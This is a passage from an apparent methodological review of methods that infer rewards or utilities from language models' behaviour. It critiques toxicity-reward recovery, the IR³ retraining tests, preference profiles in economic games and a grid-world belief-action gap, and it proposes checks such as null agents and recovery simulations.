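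The researchers also ran the method on models whose training had gone badly. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified every comment as non-toxic, and the one from the larger model identified only 18% of the toxic comments. To find out why, the researchers compared toxicity scores before and after training and found that most had hardly changed. The models' behaviour had never expressed the intended utility, so the method could not recover it. This case belongs in the second row of the table above, but without the comparison of toxicity scores it would have looked like the third.

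The same check casts doubt on one of the successful runs. The researchers trained fresh models on the recovered rewards and measured how often they produced toxic text:

| Model | Before training | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the recovered reward | Trained on the reward from the failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

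For the smaller model, the true and recovered rewards both halved the rate. For the larger model, even the true reward lowered it by only 1.5 percentage points, so the close match between 22.2% and 22.3% is weak evidence that the recovered reward is right. Although the larger model's behaviour had changed so little, the reward recovered from it was more accurate than the one recovered from the smaller model.

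The source of the examples in the main experiment may explain this. The method drew its toxic and non-toxic examples from a pool of 1,500 texts. From its description, the pool seems to be the labelled Jigsaw training set, used as a stand-in for "perfect demonstrations". If so, the method learned which texts were toxic from the labels, and it could have found much the same reward whatever the model had learned, which is the case in the last row of the table. A tester could check this with a null agent, by running the whole pipeline on text from two copies of the untrained model. If the method still recovered a dislike of toxicity, that result would have to come from the labels or the embeddings.

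### A better classifier with a worse reward

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, avoided several of these problems. They trained four small language models, with 135 million to 410 million parameters, using a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before training and one from after. The method had to find a reward that scored the trained model's response higher. It represented the texts with embeddings from MiniLM, a separate small model, rather than embeddings from the toxicity classifier or the models that wrote the responses.

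The new idea was to give extra weight to "failures", meaning pairs that the current reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. One version identified failures with the help of toxicity labels, which an auditor might not have. The other used only the method's own scores. The researchers added each version to two standard methods, called maximum margin and maximum entropy, and tested them on one of the Pythia models:

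| Method | Classification (AUC) | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from own scores | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from own scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |

AUC is the chance that the reward ranks a random good text above a random bad one. The distance is a simple form of the STARC distance. It subtracts the average from each set of scores, divides each set by its total absolute size, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets, so it runs from 0 to 2. For scores that follow a bell curve, a distance of 0.63 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.80 with the true reward, and a distance of 0.82 to about 0.66.

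The best classifier was therefore further from the true reward than either standard method. The paper's text states the opposite, that the version using its own scores had the lowest distance. A likely reason for the greater distance is that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Forcing a wide gap between responses that the true reward rates as nearly equal can improve the overall order while distorting the spacing.

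Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter requirements for failures leave fewer possible rewards, and conclude that the method reduces ambiguity. For the maximum-margin method, the proof raises the required gap for failures from M to a larger number. But any reward that meets the original requirements also meets the new ones if we multiply all its scores by a large enough number. So unless something fixes the scale, the stricter requirements don't rule out any ranking of the texts. A smaller set of possible rewards is also an improvement only if it still contains the true one.

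The results also depended on how much the training had changed the models' behaviour. The researchers varied the share of pairs in which the original response was toxic and the trained one was not. When there were few such pairs, every method did badly, and the new method was sometimes worse than the standard ones. An auditor who cannot see the true reward should therefore first check how much the two models' responses differ.

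A related paper, *The Alignment Auditor* (2026), returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer, which better reflects ambiguity in the result. To check the distribution's coverage, a tester would have to train many models on different known rewards and confirm that each model's training had worked. This would take far more compute than simulating Boltzmann agents.

### Retraining on the recovered reward

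*IR³* derives its method from the objective used in RLHF. If training maximises the reward R minus λ times the divergence from the original model, the best possible trained model gives response y to a prompt with probability

P(y) = P₀(y) · exp(R(y)/λ) / Z

Here P₀(y) is the original model's probability, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Boltzmann rule with a choice precision of 1/λ, except that it starts from the original model's habits instead of from equal chances. Taking logarithms gives

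R(y)/λ = log(P(y)/P₀(y)) + log Z

The method can therefore infer rewards from how training changed the probabilities of responses. If training made one response four times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by λ · log 8, or about 2.1λ. Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so the method can identify rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

The method avoids calculating these probabilities by training a neural network to pick out the trained model's response when it is shown alongside four from the original model. To do this well, the network has to give each response a score that matches the formula.

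The formula also shows that the method recovers the utility the model currently has, which may differ from the intended one. If training stopped when every log-ratio was only half its final size, the method would return half the intended reward differences, and that would correctly describe the model. Halving all the differences leaves a correlation unchanged, but training that had progressed further on some topics than on others would lower it, so a poor score could be caused by the training.

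For five reward models used as the true reward, the rank correlation between true and recovered scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper notes that a high correlation is not enough, because the recovered reward may be wrong where it matters most in training. Suppose it overrates one response in a thousand by 5λ and is right about the rest. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 2λ, the correlation is still above 0.99. But a model trained on this reward would give the overrated responses about 13% of the time instead of 0.1%, because the error multiplies their odds by exp(5), or about 148. Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward had a similar fault, which barely showed in a distance measured on random movements.

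*IR³* therefore adds a second test. It trains a new copy of the original model on the recovered reward, with the same settings as before, and compares it with the first trained model. GPT-4 judged which model's responses were better:

| Model | Average true reward | Wins against the first trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.15 | 18% |
| Trained to imitate the first trained model's responses | 3.78 | 39% |
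| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48% |
| Trained by DPO | 4.52 | 50% |
| First trained model | 4.55 | 50% |

Training on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the original gain in true reward. This rules out large errors of the kind in the example, at least for responses that training can reach from the same starting point. The paper also cites as evidence of success a low divergence from the first trained model, averaging 0.026 across the five reward models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original model's divergence was only 0.046 before any retraining.

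DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model directly on the pairs of responses without building a separate reward, reproduced the behaviour slightly better than retraining on the recovered reward did. A model can therefore behave like the original even if nobody has recovered a reward that would work in other environments. Retraining measures regret only in the original environment. A harder test would use the recovered reward to train a different language model, or the same one on new kinds of prompt, and then score the result with the true reward.

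Patel and colleagues also ran a retraining test. Models trained on their recovered reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a reward recovered by a standard method and 4% for the true reward. The test could therefore distinguish the true reward from the recovered ones. It could not for Joselowitz and colleagues' larger model, where all the results were between 22% and 24%.

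### What the two rewards share

Using a language model as the generating agent removes the most obvious match between simulator and inference, but others can remain:

| Study | What the recovered reward is built on | What it shares with the rest of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Embeddings from the original Pythia model | The generating agent started from the same model, and Jigsaw comments appear in both training and testing |
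| Patel and colleagues | Embeddings from MiniLM | The prompts for training and for inference came from the same dataset |
| *IR³* | Features from a language model, by default Llama-2-7B | The generating agent started from Llama-2-7B, and its training pursued the objective that the method assumes |

Shared embeddings make a test easier if they give the method the same features that shaped the agent's behaviour. This seems to matter little for *IR³*, since results were almost the same with features from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

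The shared objective is a more serious concern, because the method assumes that the model reached the best trade-off between reward and divergence, and the researchers trained the model to seek exactly that trade-off. Real training only approximates the optimum, so the test is not fully matched. But the test cannot show how well the method would work on a model trained in stages, with several rewards or with a different algorithm, as commercial models usually are. A tester could change these conditions one at a time, as in any mismatched test.

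All three studies also compare the trained model with the original. An outside auditor often has no access to the original and would have to use a substitute. The method would then attribute every difference between the substitute and the trained model to the reward.

### Twenty-four profiles in three games

Instilling a utility through instructions takes much less work than training. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote 24 descriptions of what an agent cares about and gave them to three open-weight models with 27 to 31 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each model then played three games against a simple program whose strategy was described in the prompt.

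In the public goods game, players can give up tokens to increase the total earned by both. In the collective-risk game, they may lose part of their savings if they don't contribute enough between them. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. The players' actions also affect an environmental score, which is separate from their earnings.

The inference method assumes the utility

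U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE

where X is the agent's own earnings, Y the other player's and E the environmental score. The weights θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ represent concern for money, equality and the environment. Their sizes add up to one, and θₑ is negative for an agent that likes inequality. The altruism parameter θₐ is the share of the concern for money that goes to the other player.

The behavioural model allows for five kinds of imperfection. The agent may choose imprecisely, discount the future, look only one step ahead on some decisions, favour or avoid its last action, or occasionally pick at random. A Bayesian method estimates these together with the preferences, using 500 scenarios per game. The models played 100 of the scenarios ten times each, which helps to separate random choice from preference.

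Intended and inferred values correlated at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. These correlations pool four parameters, and many of the intended values are at the ends of the scale, which makes high correlations easier to reach. The method was less successful with intermediate values. On average, it estimated a money weight of 0.47 for profiles with an intended weight of 1/3, and 0.48 for those with an intended weight of 1/2.

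Part of the problem may be that the intended weights are uncertain, because the prompts don't state any. They describe the agent, for instance, as caring "strongly about both" its own wealth and the environment, and tell it to find the best balance. The researchers read this as weights of 1/2 each, which makes one unit of the environmental score worth exactly one token. A model could follow the instruction faithfully and still weigh the two differently.

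The environment-only profile has a clearer target, an environmental weight of 1. Its average estimates were 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the common-pool game, or its scenarios may make the weight hard to infer, since drawing less from the resource can also raise a player's own earnings. A recovery simulation with a true weight of 1 and the same scenarios would help to decide between these explanations. Estimates close to 1 would make the language models the more likely cause, while estimates near 0.4 would suggest the method was. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports such a simulation.

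Abels and colleagues ran a different check, in which they fixed the preferences at their intended values, refitted only the five imperfections and predicted choices in new scenarios. The predictions were worse, on every measure and in every game, than when the preferences were fitted too. The departures from the instructions are therefore systematic and not just sampling error. They could still come from a wrong behavioural model, since fitted preferences can compensate for its mistakes, as the utilities did for a missing discount in an earlier example.

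Transfer between games gives some evidence against that. Estimates from one game generally correlated with those from another about as strongly as the intended values did, and sometimes more strongly. This implies that some departures from the instructions recur across games, as we would expect if they came from the models. But a bias in the method that affected all three games would also recur, and the way to find it would be to test the method on simulated agents.

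The researchers also used all the parameters fitted in one game to predict actions in another. Accuracy mostly matched or exceeded that of a benchmark agent that had the intended preferences and played almost perfectly. This comparison favours the transferred model because it includes the language model's typical imperfections and the benchmark does not. To isolate the effect of the preferences, the tester could give the benchmark the same fitted imperfections.

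The expressed utility can also depend on how the tester measures it. Without any profile, all three models valued their own and the other player's money about equally in standard questionnaires on social preferences, but their altruism in the games was close to zero. Zhou and Ackerman found a similar difference between what models chose and what they worked for. The tester therefore has to measure the expressed utility in the kind of situation that the inference will use.

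One of the 24 profiles is a null agent, which is told that money, equality and the environment do not matter. The researchers left it out of the comparisons with intended values because the weights must add up to one and so cannot all be zero. To fit such an agent, the method would have to describe it as caring about something but choosing at random. It would be useful to know whether the method does this or gives a confident estimate of a preference instead. The other profiles mention only motives that the utility function contains. A profile that valued something else, such as keeping promises, would show how the method misreads a motive it has no parameter for.

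### A control with optimal actions

When a method describes a language model's behaviour badly, the tester wants to know whether it could describe any agent's behaviour better. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, collecting a key and passing through a locked door on the way to the goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned about it and chose one of four directions.

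The method calculates each state's value as a weighted sum of features taken from the model's internal activity. It then applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to the states each move would lead to. When fitted to the model's own moves, it predicted 45% of held-out moves correctly. When the researchers made the model choose without reasoning first, accuracy was 29%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

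Either the features cannot represent a sensible preference in this task, or the model's moves do not follow one closely. To tell which, the researchers fitted the same method to the moves of an optimal planner. The method recovered the structure of those moves substantially better, so the features can represent a preference for reaching the goal efficiently. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the language model chose its moves with some deliberate randomness, which limits how well any method can predict them. A planner that made random mistakes at a similar rate would be a closer control.

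The answer affects the paper's main measure, the *belief–action gap*, which is how much value the model loses by not making the best move given what it seems to believe about its position. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, which Okcu and colleagues interpret as closer agreement between belief and action. But the calculation uses the inferred values, and if these are wrong, a move that suits the model's real preferences will count as inconsistent. Part of the gap will then come from errors in the inference. The tester could estimate that part by running the same calculation on simulated agents that always act on their beliefs, whose true gap is zero.
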